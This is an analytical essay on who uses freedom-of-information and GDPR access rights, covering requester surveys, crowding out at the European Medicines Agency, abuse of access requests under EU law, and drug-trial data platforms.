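Wagner and Cuillier surveyed 330 people who had filed requests with federal, state or local offices in the United States. In late 2021 they emailed 707 users of MuckRock, a nonprofit that helps people file requests, and 113 completed the survey. They then advertised on social media and on email lists, including those of the American Bar Association and Investigative Reporters & Editors, and got 109 more responses. In mid-2022 they drew 501 names from request logs, and 108 of those people responded.

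The for-profit group consisted of 69 lawyers and commercial requesters, and the public-interest group consisted of 240 journalists, academics, private citizens and nonprofit staff. The analysis excluded 21 people who described themselves as "other". Respondents rated how often they received the records they asked for on a five-step scale from "never" to "every time".

Wagner and Cuillier then used each person's answers to ten questions to predict which group the person belonged to. With the other nine answers held equal, each step up the success scale was associated with 63% higher odds that the respondent was a for-profit requester. This does not mean that for-profit requesters are 63% more likely to get their records. For-profit requesters were also more likely to sue over a refusal, while public-interest requesters were more likely to appeal. The groups did not differ significantly in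 overall satisfaction.

This is decent evidence that for-profit requesters do better, but much weaker evidence about why. Wagner and Cuillier suggest that for-profit requesters know the process and can pay for it, but also that they ask for routine records that certainly exist and embarrass nobody, while journalists and curious citizens often ask for records that may not exist or could embarrass someone. The answers about legal exemptions fit the second explanation. Public-interest requesters had more trouble with the exemptions for national security and trade secrets, and for-profit requesters with the one for privacy. The analysis did not adjust for the agency or the type of record, so it cannot separate the effect of skill from that of the subject requested.

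The for-profit group also does not represent companies well. About 43 of its 69 members were lawyers, some of whom may have been asking for clients' own immigration files, and about 26 were commercial requesters. Wagner and Cuillier acknowledge undersampling commercial requesters. For-profit requesters made up 5% of respondents in the first wave, compared with 41% in the wave drawn from request logs.

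In 2025 Cuillier and Wagner published a second paper, *The document divide*, on who requesters are. It appears to use the same 330 respondents. According to a summary by the Brechner Freedom of Information Project (2025), which Cuillier directs, they differ from the American public as follows:

| | Requesters surveyed | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 62% | 50% |
| White | 88% | 73% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 88% | 25% |
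| Politically liberal | 60% | 25% |

The way the survey recruited people must be part of why it describes requesters as an elite. Nearly everybody on a bar association's email list has a law degree, and people who subscribe to a newsletter about public records are not typical requesters either. The wave drawn from request logs is the best of the three, but only about one person in five responded. It would also have missed most immigrants asking for their own files, because released logs usually omit their names. These immigrants are the largest group of federal requesters, and the survey almost entirely leaves them out.

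Some of the finer comparisons depend on very few people. The summary reports that Black requesters trusted the system least, but the first paper lists only ten Black respondents. The evidence that requesters lean liberal is stronger. Among public-interest requesters, 63% were liberal and 7% conservative, compared with 52% and 31% of for-profit requesters. Rich, educated men were more likely to sue, which would help explain unequal results if suing works. None of this shows whether heavy users crowd out other requesters, since a lawyer who sues for a record doesn't necessarily delay anyone else's request.

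### Galanter's repeat players

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), an article about courts by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, gives a general explanation of why experienced parties do better. It divides court users into *one-shotters*, who go to court rarely, and *repeat players*, who go often. Somebody suing over a car accident is a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player.

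Repeat players have advantages even if the judge is impartial and the rules are neutral. They know what to expect and can write their forms and contracts accordingly. They have specialists at hand and spread the cost over many cases. They get to know the court's staff. Because no single case matters much to them, they can accept a loss in one to do better overall, whereas a one-shotter may have everything at stake and has to take the safest offer.

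Repeat players can also try to shape the rules. An insurer can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones likely to set a helpful precedent, so that the case law gradually comes to favor it. One-shotters have no reason to care about later cases. Galanter noted that repeat players are usually richer than one-shotters, but thought that being a repeat player was an advantage in itself.

A document reseller fits this description well, because it knows which form to name, which exemption to expect and whom to telephone. But in Galanter's typical lawsuit the repeat player and the one-shotter are opponents, whereas the reseller and the reporter are both requesters, dealing with an agency that handles more requests than either of them. The argument therefore gives reason to expect that experienced requesters will get better answers, but not that reporters will get worse ones as a result.

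The survey only partly supports Galanter's argument. For-profit requesters were more willing to sue, as he would expect. But after controlling for their other answers, they did not file significantly more often than public-interest requesters, so frequency alone cannot explain their success. Repeat players may also work on behalf of one-shotters. The immigration law firms that send ICE hundreds of requests do so for clients who will each need their file once. Galanter thought one-shotters could gain by organising into groups that act as repeat players, as workers do in unions. MuckRock, which has helped with more than 120,000 requests since 2010, does some of this for individual requesters.

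### Control over what gets asked

Under FOIA, a company has little direct control over what reporters and others can ask for, even if it files a thousand requests for bid summaries. Indirect control is more plausible.

Heavy requesters can influence which records an agency prepares for release. The FDA issues 10,000 to 12,000 inspection reports a year, and the head of its FOIA programme told Kwoka that requesters ask for only 25% to 35% of them. Staff never review the rest for release. Resellers are the main buyers of these reports, so they largely decide which factories' inspections people outside the agency can read about, and they charge for access. Their influence is weak, though, because a reporter could still request any of the remaining reports, and the agency released 93% of requested reports in full.

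Repeat players can also lobby over the law itself. Wagner and Cuillier cite research finding that corporate interests have worked for decades to shape freedom-of-information laws in their favour. Resellers have a motive to do this too. When the New York Times asked John Day of Day & Day about a proposal that the Defense Logistics Agency publish its contract records without waiting for requests, he answered, "a good part of our business would go away". His answer doesn't establish that resellers have blocked any such change.

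Companies can also monitor who is requesting information. Merck sent the FDA 373 requests in fiscal 2013, and more than 80% of them were for information about other people's FOIA requests. FOIAengine collects request logs and sells information from them to hedge funds, law firms, trade associations and political organisations. The European Medicines Agency used to tell a company only that a "pharmaceutical company" or "law firm" had asked for the company's documents, but it now names the organisation, according to Mondaq's *EMA's revised approach to disclosure of the parties who request access*. Prescrire (2022), a French nonprofit that publishes independent journals on medicines, objected that drug companies could use the name to intimidate small organisations, but did not report a case of this. If researchers did avoid some questions for fear of a company's lawyers, request logs would not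 show it.

### Whether company requests make others wait

Scholars assert crowding out more often than they test for it. In the abstract of *FOIA, Inc.*, Kwoka wrote that companies had "potentially crowded out" journalists, and the review on Jotwell called the point contested. Wagner and Cuillier state without qualification that for-profit requests crowd out public-interest ones, but their survey did not test this. They did ask how serious a problem delay was, and the answers of for-profit and public-interest requesters did not differ significantly. That is weak evidence either way, because a long queue delays companies too.

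A proper test would compare waiting times at the same agency with and without the company requests. The EPA came close to providing one in 2016, when it launched the second version of an online search tool for property records. By its own estimate, requests for these records made up about 80% of its requests. If they had been delaying everyone else, the remaining requesters' waits should have fallen after the launch. Kwoka expected them to fall, but wrote only two months later, too early to know.

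Crowding out may be less severe than the totals suggest, because agencies sort requests into simple and complex ones. A reseller asking for a standard form and a reporter asking for a year of emails may be in different queues, even if the same staff handle both. But simple requests are slow too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press*, they took more than twice the legal deadline on average across the government in the latest year it had figures for.

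Companies are not the only heavy users. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands of requests in 2024, sometimes several in a minute, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Too many FOIA requests, too little transparency*. Large numbers of requests have the same effect on the queue whether they come from a nonprofit or a company, and a rule that reserved places for nonprofits would have protected Heritage's requests.

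### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes both the type of every requester and the size of its backlog, information that is hard to find together for American agencies. Under an access policy that took effect in 2010, requesters can ask for meeting minutes, technical papers and *clinical study reports*, the very long accounts of drug trials that companies submit when they seek approval.

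Ferran and Nevitt (2019), in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, examined EMA's figures for 2016. They counted drug companies, lawyers and consultants as commercial, because most of the lawyers and consultants come from the industry or work for it under contract. They counted patients, health professionals, academics, nonprofits and public bodies as non-commercial. The later columns below use the same grouping for figures from EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2024* (2025) and *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026).

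| | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial share of requests | 76% | 70% | 67% |
| Commercial share of pages released | 46% | 52% | 65% |
| Non-commercial share of requests | 19% | 23% | 31% |
| Non-commercial share of pages released | 52% | 44% | 31% |

The rest went to the media and a few others. Non-commercial requesters have been sending a growing share of the requests but receiving a shrinking share of the pages. They may now be asking for shorter documents, or their large requests may be stuck in the queue. The page counts also vary widely from year to year. In 2024, nonprofits sent 12 of the 520 requests and received a fifth of all the pages. In 2025, they sent 7 and received 696 pages, less than 1%.

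EMA had too little capacity in 2025. It received 732 requests and closed 475, and it ended the year with 421 not started and 65 in progress. Non-commercial requesters sent 245 of the 732. Without the commercial requests, EMA could have answered all 245 within the year, assuming every request took the same amount of work. It therefore resembles the invented office with 100 places much more than the one with 400.

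That is the best evidence here for crowding out, but it is indirect. Some requests take more work than others, because staff have to check each page for personal data and trade secrets. In 2016, academics alone received almost a third of all the pages EMA released, so they may have delayed companies as much as companies delayed them. Companies do not appear to have deterred academics either. Between 2024 and 2025, commercial requests rose by a third and academic ones nearly tripled, from 48 to 137. Media requests fell from 28 to 11, and the annexes do not include a reason.

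EMA also had a rule that limited how much heavy users could crowd out others. Its executive director, Emer Cooke, wrote in a letter published by Prescrire that staff worked on only one request per requester at a time. A firm with 40 requests therefore had no more in progress than a professor with one, which protected occasional users without anyone having to decide who deserved priority. In 2019, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, dismissed a complaint from a person who had sent 40 requests in little more than a year, and found that the queue promoted fairness among applicants.

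Prescrire, which sends many requests, thinks the rule works against it. It wrote that a request for one long document can block all its others for months, which forces it to censor itself. It asked EMA to give fair consideration to requesters with no ties to industry, and Cooke replied that preferential treatment would breach the principle of fairness to every requester. A drug company could presumably get round the rule by asking through several law firms and consultants, each of which counts as a separate requester, but a small journal can't afford to do that. So a limit per requester may stop the least sophisticated heavy users but not the richest, though EMA's figures cannot show whether companies have tried this.

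The European Ombudsman took a different view of a later version of these rules. In December 2023, in *European Medicines Agency access to documents practices*, the Ombudsman criticised EMA for two practices, including placing certain requests in a chronological queue. The inquiry also concerned limits on how much one person could ask for, and arose from a case in which EMA had allowed a requester only two documents per request.

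EMA has also rationed access by limiting who can apply. Before Brexit, its board decided to process requests only from EU citizens and from people and organisations based in the EU, to protect its ability to carry out its legal duties. This excluded an American academic with no European colleague, but not a multinational company with a European subsidiary.

Researchers who use EMA's documents have reported longer waits. *Open data 5 years on* describes how a team asked in January 2011 for trial reports on the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and received 16 of them, totalling 25,453 pages, within four months. As demand grew, later requests took longer to fill and the documents came in smaller batches. The *Index of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine industry clinical study programmes* reports a worse case. A researcher who worked on it asked for the reports on HPV vaccines in May 2014.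 EMA at first refused, citing commercial interests, and lost on appeal, but more than three years after the request it had released only 18 reports, all incomplete. Commercial requesters sent most of the requests in this period, so they may well have lengthened the wait, though the refusal, the appeal and redaction could also explain much of it.

EMA could use its own records to come close to settling whether company requests crowd out others. It reports who sent the requests it received separately from how it decided the ones it closed. In 2024 it closed 148 of 596 requests because the requester withdrew or never clarified what they wanted. The case for crowding out would be much stronger if most of those requesters were academics who had given up waiting than if most were companies that had found the document elsewhere.

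### What company requests pay for, and what a few others achieve

One defence of heavy commercial use is that companies pay for the system. Their fees could, in principle, fund the staff who handle their requests. The invented office with 100 places would need 250 more to answer everyone, and to fund them companies would have to pay about 83% of the cost of their own requests.

Actual fees are far lower. The FDA spent $33.6 million on FOIA in fiscal 2013 and collected about $328,000 from commercial requesters, even though they sent three-quarters of its requests, according to *Inside FOIA, Inc*. It charged nothing for over 40% of the commercial requests. Across the government, agencies have recovered less than 1% of their costs, excluding litigation, in every year since fiscal 2015, according to Americans for Prosperity's *A modest proposal for fee reform*. At 1%, companies in the invented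 office would fund three extra places at most. Recovery may be low partly because agencies can charge only their direct costs and, as Kwoka notes, don't record what each request costs them.

Another defence, that company requests bring records into the open, is only partly right. Other people do sometimes benefit, as when a firm checks land for contamination before a sale and so protects the buyer. But when a reseller puts a record in a database that costs $1,800 a year, mainly people in the trade can see it. Agencies have to post a released record online only once it has been requested three times, so if only the reseller asks, the record can stay off the public web. Publishing such records without waiting for requests would serve more people and reduce the number of requests.

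The value of a right to information does not depend on the number of public-interest requests. *Dark deserts* (Posner, Ferdman and Cuillier, 2025) describes journalists as a proxy for citizens, however few requests they send, because they acquire the records, make sense of them and pass on what they find. Wagner and Cuillier cite a finding that 90% of the stories entered in the Investigative Reporters & Editors contest drew on public records. They also cite an estimate that each dollar spent on journalism based on public records brings society $287 in benefits, through more efficient government and lives saved. Any such figure depends heavily on which investigations the economist puts a value on, and most requests lead to no story, so multiplying it by the number of requests would not give the total benefit.

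Early versions of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein came out through FOIA requests, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and Congress eventually required the government to release all of them. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, got the computer program that the EPA was using to forecast how carmakers would respond to proposed limits on greenhouse gas emissions, according to Americans for Prosperity's list of what nonprofits have obtained. Anyone could then check the forecasts behind a national rule, which matters more to the public than several thousand bid summaries.

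This reply answers the complaint about shares, but it makes crowding out look worse. If most of the public value comes from a few requests, losing one of them to a queue can do more harm than delaying a hundred others. The oseltamivir reports that EMA released in 2011 went into a 2014 Cochrane review, a standard type of systematic review in medicine. It was the first Cochrane review to use all the relevant full trial reports on a drug. If EMA had taken as long over those reports as it did over the HPV ones, the reviewers would still have been waiting for some of them in 2014.

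## Who asks for their own data under the GDPR, and why

Under the GDPR's right of access, people can request only their own data, so a company can't use it to collect records for its own business, as resellers do under FOIA. People's reasons for asking vary widely, from curiosity about what data a shop holds on them to wanting evidence for a case against an employer. But a company can still send requests on behalf of thousands of clients.

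### What Article 15 gives, and how a request runs

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, surveyed organisations about the right of access in 2024. Its report, *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025), divides the right into three parts. A person can find out whether an organisation holds data about them, get a copy, and get an explanation of how the organisation uses the data, including why it holds them, who has received them and how long it will keep them. When an organisation makes a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15 also requires it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which makes the right relevant to scrutiny of automated systems.

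Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and she wants to know why. She can ask for her data by email or letter, without mentioning the GDPR. The bank can ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who she is. If it holds a lot of data about her, it can ask which part she wants. Staff then search the bank's systems, take out anything that would harm other people's rights, and reply, normally within a month. If the bank refuses the request, it must tell her why. Unless she complains to the regulator or sues, nobody outside the bank is likely to check whether the reply was complete.

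Few people specifically ask for an explanation of how an organisation uses their data. In the EDPB's survey, 44% of organisations said that none of the requests they received in 2023 did so. A general request also covers the explanation, but someone who doesn't know to expect one may not notice if it is missing.

### How many people know of the right, and how many have used it

The best European survey evidence dates from March 2019, when Special Eurobarometer 487a, a European Commission survey of about 27,000 people, asked about each data right separately. Of those surveyed, 65% had heard of the right to access their data and 18% said they had used it. So more than a quarter of those who knew of the right said they had used it, which would be a very high rate for a freedom-of-information law. If the 18% is right, over 70 million people had used it.

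The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, commissioned a more recent survey, the *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025). It covered 8,019 people online in January and February 2025, plus 500 people with very low or no digital skills by telephone. Among the online group, 45% knew they had a legal right to find out whether a company stores their data and to get copies. The figure was 36% a year earlier, but the ICO reworded the question in between, so the rise may not be real.

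The ICO's headline figure, that 76% of people online have exercised an information right, is much less useful, because it covers all the rights together:

| UK, early 2025 | Online population | Very low or no digital skills |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of at least one right | 76% | 56% |
| Had used at least one | 76% | 45% |
| Had told an organisation to stop electronic marketing | 65% | 27% |
| Had used none | 21% | 53% |

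Most of the 76% had told somebody to stop sending marketing, and people who had only clicked "unsubscribe" may well have answered yes. The figure therefore overstates the share of people who request their data, probably by a lot.

People also seem to over-report using their rights. In the same survey, 6% said they had used every right on the list, which would be roughly three million adults, and the list seems to have included freedom-of-information requests. The share was 10% among people aged 18 to 34 and 2% among those aged 75 or over. It was 10% among people with a vulnerability and 4% among everyone else. People with a vulnerability may really have more disputes with organisations, but some respondents in online surveys tick every box. The age gap is a little more believable, since younger people were also more likely to have had some contact with data protection.

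Organisations report far fewer requests than the surveys of the public suggest. Of the 1,185 public bodies and companies that answered the EDPB's survey, about 74% had received ten or fewer access requests in 2023. This surprised many regulators, because some of these organisations were large, and people whose data they held had already sent regulators questions or complaints about some of them.

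The two kinds of figure contradict each other less than they seem to. If 70 million people had each sent one request, spread evenly over the EU's roughly 30 million businesses, each business would have received two or three in all the years the right has existed. But most requests probably go to a few banks, employers and online services. Many of the biggest services also let users download their data with a few clicks. A user who does this may tell a pollster that they have accessed their data, even though the company may not have logged a request.

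The EDPB thinks the organisations also undercounted, because some do not recognise requests and many have no central system for tracking them. The organisations that answered were also not typical. Fewer than one in ten of the 13,893 that regulators contacted replied, some because they had to and others by choice. The EDPB suggests that organisations without records, or afraid of an investigation, were less likely to respond. The 74% is therefore a rough figure, but better records seem unlikely to show that a typical organisation receives hundreds of requests.

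California's figures are closer to an exact count. Its privacy regulations require a business that handles the personal data of 10 million or more Californians in a year to publish how many requests it received to see data, to delete it and to opt out of its sale. The business must also publish how many it met or denied and how long it took to respond. Each kind of request has its own total, so readers don't have to guess how many were for access, as they do with the ICO's 76%. But a business can choose to count requests from everybody rather than only from Californians, so two companies' totals may cover different populations.

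Pollsters measure awareness better than the other stages at which a right loses users. Over half of British adults online do not know they can ask for copies of their data, and people surveyed by telephone knew less about every right. Much less is known about whether those who are aware have anything they want to request. The EDPB suggests that requests are few because people may not know enough about the right, or may use it only in limited circumstances, such as when they are already in a dispute.

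### Curiosity, disputes and claims

The right's designers mainly had curiosity in mind. They wanted people to be able to see what data others hold about them and check that this is lawful. Download buttons serve curiosity better than any other motive, because someone who wants to see their old searches or listening history can get them without a lawyer or any work by the company's staff.

A dispute gives people a stronger reason to ask. The employer, bank or hospital usually has the records, and a subject access request is a free way to get some of them before deciding whether to sue. Immigrants in the United States use FOIA to get their files in the same way. The leading European case began when a patient who suspected a dentist of making mistakes asked for a copy of the medical records. Requests like this serve a private interest, but they can also help scrutiny by exposing an organisation's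 misconduct.

Nobody knows what share of requests come from people in disputes. Organisations cannot require a reason, so even a company that counts its requests can only guess why people sent them. GDPR requests are therefore harder to classify than FOIA requests, which agencies at least sort into fee categories.

Claims firms pursue people's disputes as a business. A British claims management company might sign up people who took out expensive loans, ask each lender for each client's file, and look for loans that the lender should never have made. It takes its fee from any compensation. In its guidance on the right of access, the ICO tells organisations that receive such batches to consider each request individually and to check that the firm has its client's authority. The firms' requests are best counted as first-person requests, like those that American immigration lawyers send for their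 clients.

Such firms are repeat players in Galanter's sense. They could slow down other people's requests, but only at the lenders they target. Crowding out is therefore more limited than under the American FOIA, where resellers and reporters often rely on the same agency office.

Some people go further and create the dispute themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes "GDPR hopping", in which people hand over personal data so that they can later claim damages. A person can sign up for a small company's newsletter, ask for their data a couple of weeks later and wait for a late or faulty answer. Organisations that receive only a few requests a year are the easiest targets, because they are the least likely to have a procedure for handling them. The EDPB found that organisations that received more requests were more likely to comply.

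### Campaigners, drivers and researchers

In 2011 Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, asked Facebook for his data under the law that preceded the GDPR and received a file of more than 1,200 pages, including messages he had deleted. He published the categories of data, filed complaints with the Irish regulator and showed others how to ask, and tens of thousands did. Schrems later founded noyb, a privacy group that uses access requests to test companies. In January 2019 it filed complaints against eight streaming services, including Netflix and Spotify, after none fully answered its test requests. In 2023 the Swedish regulator fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million, for giving users unclear information about their data.

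Campaigners such as Max Schrems request their own files in the public interest, to find out how a company treats all its users. One well-chosen request can be enough, because if the company's automatic system sends Schrems an incomplete file, it is probably sending incomplete files to everyone else too.

Gig workers have used the right collectively. Six Uber drivers asked the company for their data and for information on how its systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. Turki reports that in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. Four other Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after Uber's software had flagged suspected fraud. In three of the four cases the court found that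 Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in the decisions, because it had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software.

Worker Info Exchange, a British nonprofit, helped the drivers organise their requests and pooled the responses. A driver who sees only their own pay and ratings can't tell whether an odd result is a mistake or a policy, but several drivers who compare their files may be able to.

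Researchers work in a similar way. *Researching with Data Rights* (2020), by the legal scholars Jef Ausloos and Michael Veale, sets out how academics can use the right of access to study companies that would otherwise refuse to share data. In the usual design, often called data donation, participants request or download their own data and pass some of it to the researchers. The company cannot choose the research question and, unlike under the DSA, no regulator has to approve the project. But participants have to send the requests, wait, and trust a university with files that may be very personal, so those who take part are unlikely to be typical users.

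### What requesters receive

For *Human-GDPR Interaction* (2022), Alex Bowyer and colleagues at Newcastle University followed ten people who each sent four or five access requests. They interviewed the participants during the process and went through the returned data with them. Many companies did not comply fully, and many replies were poor. Participants had hoped to understand what companies did with their data or to use it themselves, but mostly could not do either. They came away trusting the companies less and feeling no more powerful, although more open companies earned some trust.

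Ten people are too few to show how often companies fail, but a larger audit found similar problems. For *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Jacob Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann sent requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, the makers fulfilled 15% to 53% of the requests, 19% to 26% of makers could not be reached or never replied, and 7% to 13% of the answers contained deceptive or misleading statements. The results got worse between 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the last round, although the law had greatly raised the possible fines.

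Regulators rated organisations more favourably. In the EDPB's exercise, eleven regulators judged compliance high, one very high and seven average, while ten couldn't say because the results were too varied or the respondents too few. But they based these ratings mostly on questionnaires that organisations had filled in about themselves. Kröger and colleagues sent real requests and checked the responses, which is a much better test. However, they sampled only app makers, and a German bank probably complies better than the maker of a simple app.

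The ICO's survey also had a milder finding, that 61% of people who had asked for copies of their information were satisfied with the experience, up from 54% in 2024. Some of them presumably wanted one document and got it. Others may have been satisfied with an incomplete response, because people rarely know what an organisation has left out. Several regulators told the EDPB that some organisations search only their most commonly used databases, or send everyone the same predefined set of data.

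### Whether asking for another purpose is abuse

In the dental patient's case in 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that people need not give reasons for requesting their data. It also ruled that an organisation cannot refuse them because they want the data for something other than checking that its use is lawful. Organisations had long argued that the GDPR's exception for "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, in Article 12(5), should cover people who want evidence for a lawsuit. The court ruled the same way in 2024 in a case about a bank.

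In January 2025 the court ruled on a man who had sent the Austrian regulator 77 complaints in about 20 months. It held that a large number of complaints was not enough to make them excessive, and that the regulator had to show an abusive intention. The case concerned complaints to a regulator, but the relevant GDPR wording is the same for people's requests for their own data.

The newsletter strategy reached the CJEU in *Brillen Rottler*. A man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of a family-run German optician and sent an access request 13 days later. The optician refused, and he sought compensation. According to the CJEU's March 2026 press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, an organisation may refuse a request as abusive if the person made it solely to claim compensation later for an alleged breach. This can apply even to a first request, though datenschutz notizen,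 a German data protection blog, calls the threshold strict and hard to meet. Greenberg Traurig notes that a wrongful refusal can itself entitle someone to damages, but a person who hands over data in order to create a claim cannot recover for the resulting loss of control, because they caused it. MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* argues that the ruling has to be read together with the earlier two and is consistent with them, since people may request their data to gather evidence but not to invent a grievance.

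The European Commission proposed a broader rule in November 2025, in a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal, as quoted in a note on Mondaq, would let an organisation refuse a request, or charge for it, when the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The organisation would have to prove the abuse only to a "reasonable level". The Commission's explanatory text would also treat overly broad requests as excessive.

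The Commission's phrase can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, a purpose unrelated to data protection is not enough to make a request abusive. The note on Mondaq leans this way. On a broad reading, the unrelated purpose is itself the abuse, so an employer could refuse a request from anyone who was preparing a case. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, argues that the broad reading would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling. Europe's data protection regulators took a middle position in February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they welcomed a definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention instead of the purpose of the request.

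The member states' governments moved towards the regulators' view. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June 2026, makes the test whether the organisation can demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, and deliberately provoking a breach to claim compensation. But it also lists using the right with the intention of adversely affecting a court procedure. A worker who collects evidence for a tribunal does not normally mean to disrupt it, but an employer's lawyer would surely argue otherwise.

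| | What makes a request abusive | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice | A proven abusive intention, such as asking only to claim compensation | Binding in the EU |
| Commission's proposal | Abusing the right for purposes other than data protection | Under negotiation |
| Member states' June draft | A proven abusive intention, including one to harm a court procedure | Draft; governments agreed their position in October |
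| UK's 2025 Act | No new test; limits how far organisations must search | In force |

The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position, and Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects it to do so in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The Parliament must then negotiate a common text with the governments, so the court's rulings remain the law for now.

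Britain considered a similar change and dropped it. An earlier bill would have let organisations refuse "vexatious" requests, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and the government left the idea out of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act instead entitles people only to what an organisation can find through a "reasonable and proportionate search". This rule took effect on 19 June 2025 and largely writes down what English courts had already decided. It applies regardless of why somebody wants the data, but it could still matter a good deal to a worker whose evidence is scattered over ten years of managers' emails.

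The case for the Commission's change is that requests cost organisations money and some people exploit them. The Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though access requests are only one part of that. The EDPB's figures suggest the burden is not widespread, since three-quarters of the organisations had at most ten requests a year. But a single request from a dismissed manager can take lawyers weeks. *Brillen Rottler* already lets companies refuse the most blatant abuses, so the proposal has less to fix than it did in November 2025.

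Much of the harm from the broad reading would fall on workers. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four workplace cases that workers or regulators had won, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that such cases would become harder to win, because workers might have to word requests more precisely, challenge refusals or hire a lawyer just to obtain the evidence. The institute is a trade-union body, and predictions of how a court would have ruled under different law are speculative. But the mechanism is plausible, because a driver who does not know that a fraud score exists cannot ask for it precisely.

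### Whether requests have exposed how automated systems work

One person's file rarely reveals much about the system that produced it. Suppose a lender calculates a credit score by multiplying each of ten facts by a weight and adding the results to a fixed starting number. A person who receives their ten facts and their score has one equation with eleven unknowns, and countless sets of weights would fit it. Eleven people whose files differed in the right ways could in principle pool them and work out the weights exactly. Real scoring systems are seldom this simple, and companies may round the scores or leave out some inputs, so in practice it would take far more people, and the result would be an estimate.

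A single request can reveal little, as the American professor David Carroll found. In 2017 he used British data protection law, as it stood before the GDPR, to ask the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica for his data. He received a spreadsheet with his voter registration details and scores for his supposed political views, but no proper account of where the data came from or how the firm had calculated the scores. The ICO ordered the firm's affiliate, SCL Elections, to give a fuller answer. It did not comply, and in January 2019 a court fined it £15,000. Carroll proved that the firm was scoring American voters, an important finding, but he never learned how the model worked.

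Pooling files from many requests has worked better than relying on individual ones. In 2018 the German nonprofits AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation asked people to request their files from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, and donate copies. Journalists at Der Spiegel and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed well over 2,000 of them and found that SCHUFA had rated some people as elevated risks although it held nothing negative about them. The project revealed something about how the system behaved that no single file could have shown. But because the donors had volunteered, the files could not show how common such ratings were among Germans in general, and SCHUFA's formula stayed secret.

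The remaining option is to ask the company for the explanation itself and go to court if it refuses. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, and Dun & Bradstreet did not necessarily have to disclose its algorithm. It could, for example, tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

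That ruling is promising for scrutiny, because knowing how different data would have changed a decision is often more useful than having the formula. However, it applies only to certain automated decisions, and each explanation covers one decision about one person. The Uber and Ola rulings went further in practice, since they required information about systems that affected every driver. But those cases took years, and winning did not guarantee an explanation. In October 2023, six months after the appeal, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had still not properly explained the automated decisions to close two drivers' accounts.

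## Drug-trial data and search data that few people request

Most organisations receive only a handful of GDPR requests a year. One common explanation is that people don't know about the right, but people may also not use a right for the other reasons in the table below, such as being able to get what they need elsewhere. These reasons call for very different remedies.

| Cause of non-use | Observation that would reveal it | Likely remedy |
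|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | People with a use for the information have never heard of the right; requests jump after publicity alone | Publicity |
| Not wanting | People who know of the right ask for other things, or ignore free samples | Different information |
| Cost of applying | People start and give up; requests rise when fees or paperwork fall | A cheaper, simpler procedure |
| Expected refusal | People who know of the right and want the information apply only after learning that others succeed | Clear criteria, published approval rates |
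| Substitute | The same people do similar work with information from elsewhere | Something the substitute lacks |

Surveys can measure lack of awareness fairly directly, as pollsters have done for GDPR rights. The other causes are harder to separate. A person who says the data isn't worth the trouble is reporting both low interest and too much effort, and might take the same data if it came with one click. The effect of expecting refusal is the hardest to measure, because approval rates leave out people who never apply. An experiment could separate the causes by telling one random group of researchers that a platform exists, telling another group its approval rate as well, offering a third help with the forms, and comparing how many apply.

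### Trial data on offer since 2013

When a drug company tests a medicine, it usually publishes averages for each group of patients. The records on each participant would let other researchers check the result or study a new question. Since 2013 many companies have offered these records, with names and other identifying details removed, through platforms that take applications. An applicant picks trials from a list and submits a research plan, which reviewers outside the company assess. If they approve it, the applicant's institution signs a contract, and the applicant usually works on the data inside a secure online system.

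*Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (Proffitt, 2016) summarises a study in the medical journal JAMA by Ann Marie Navar and colleagues at Duke University. The study covered three platforms up to the end of 2015: the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), which many drug companies share, and SOAR. Researchers had requested data from only 505 of the 3,255 available trials (15.5%). They had submitted 234 proposals, and 113 projects had signed contracts. Only five projects set out to re-analyse a trial's main result. One of those had published, and its findings contradicted the original.

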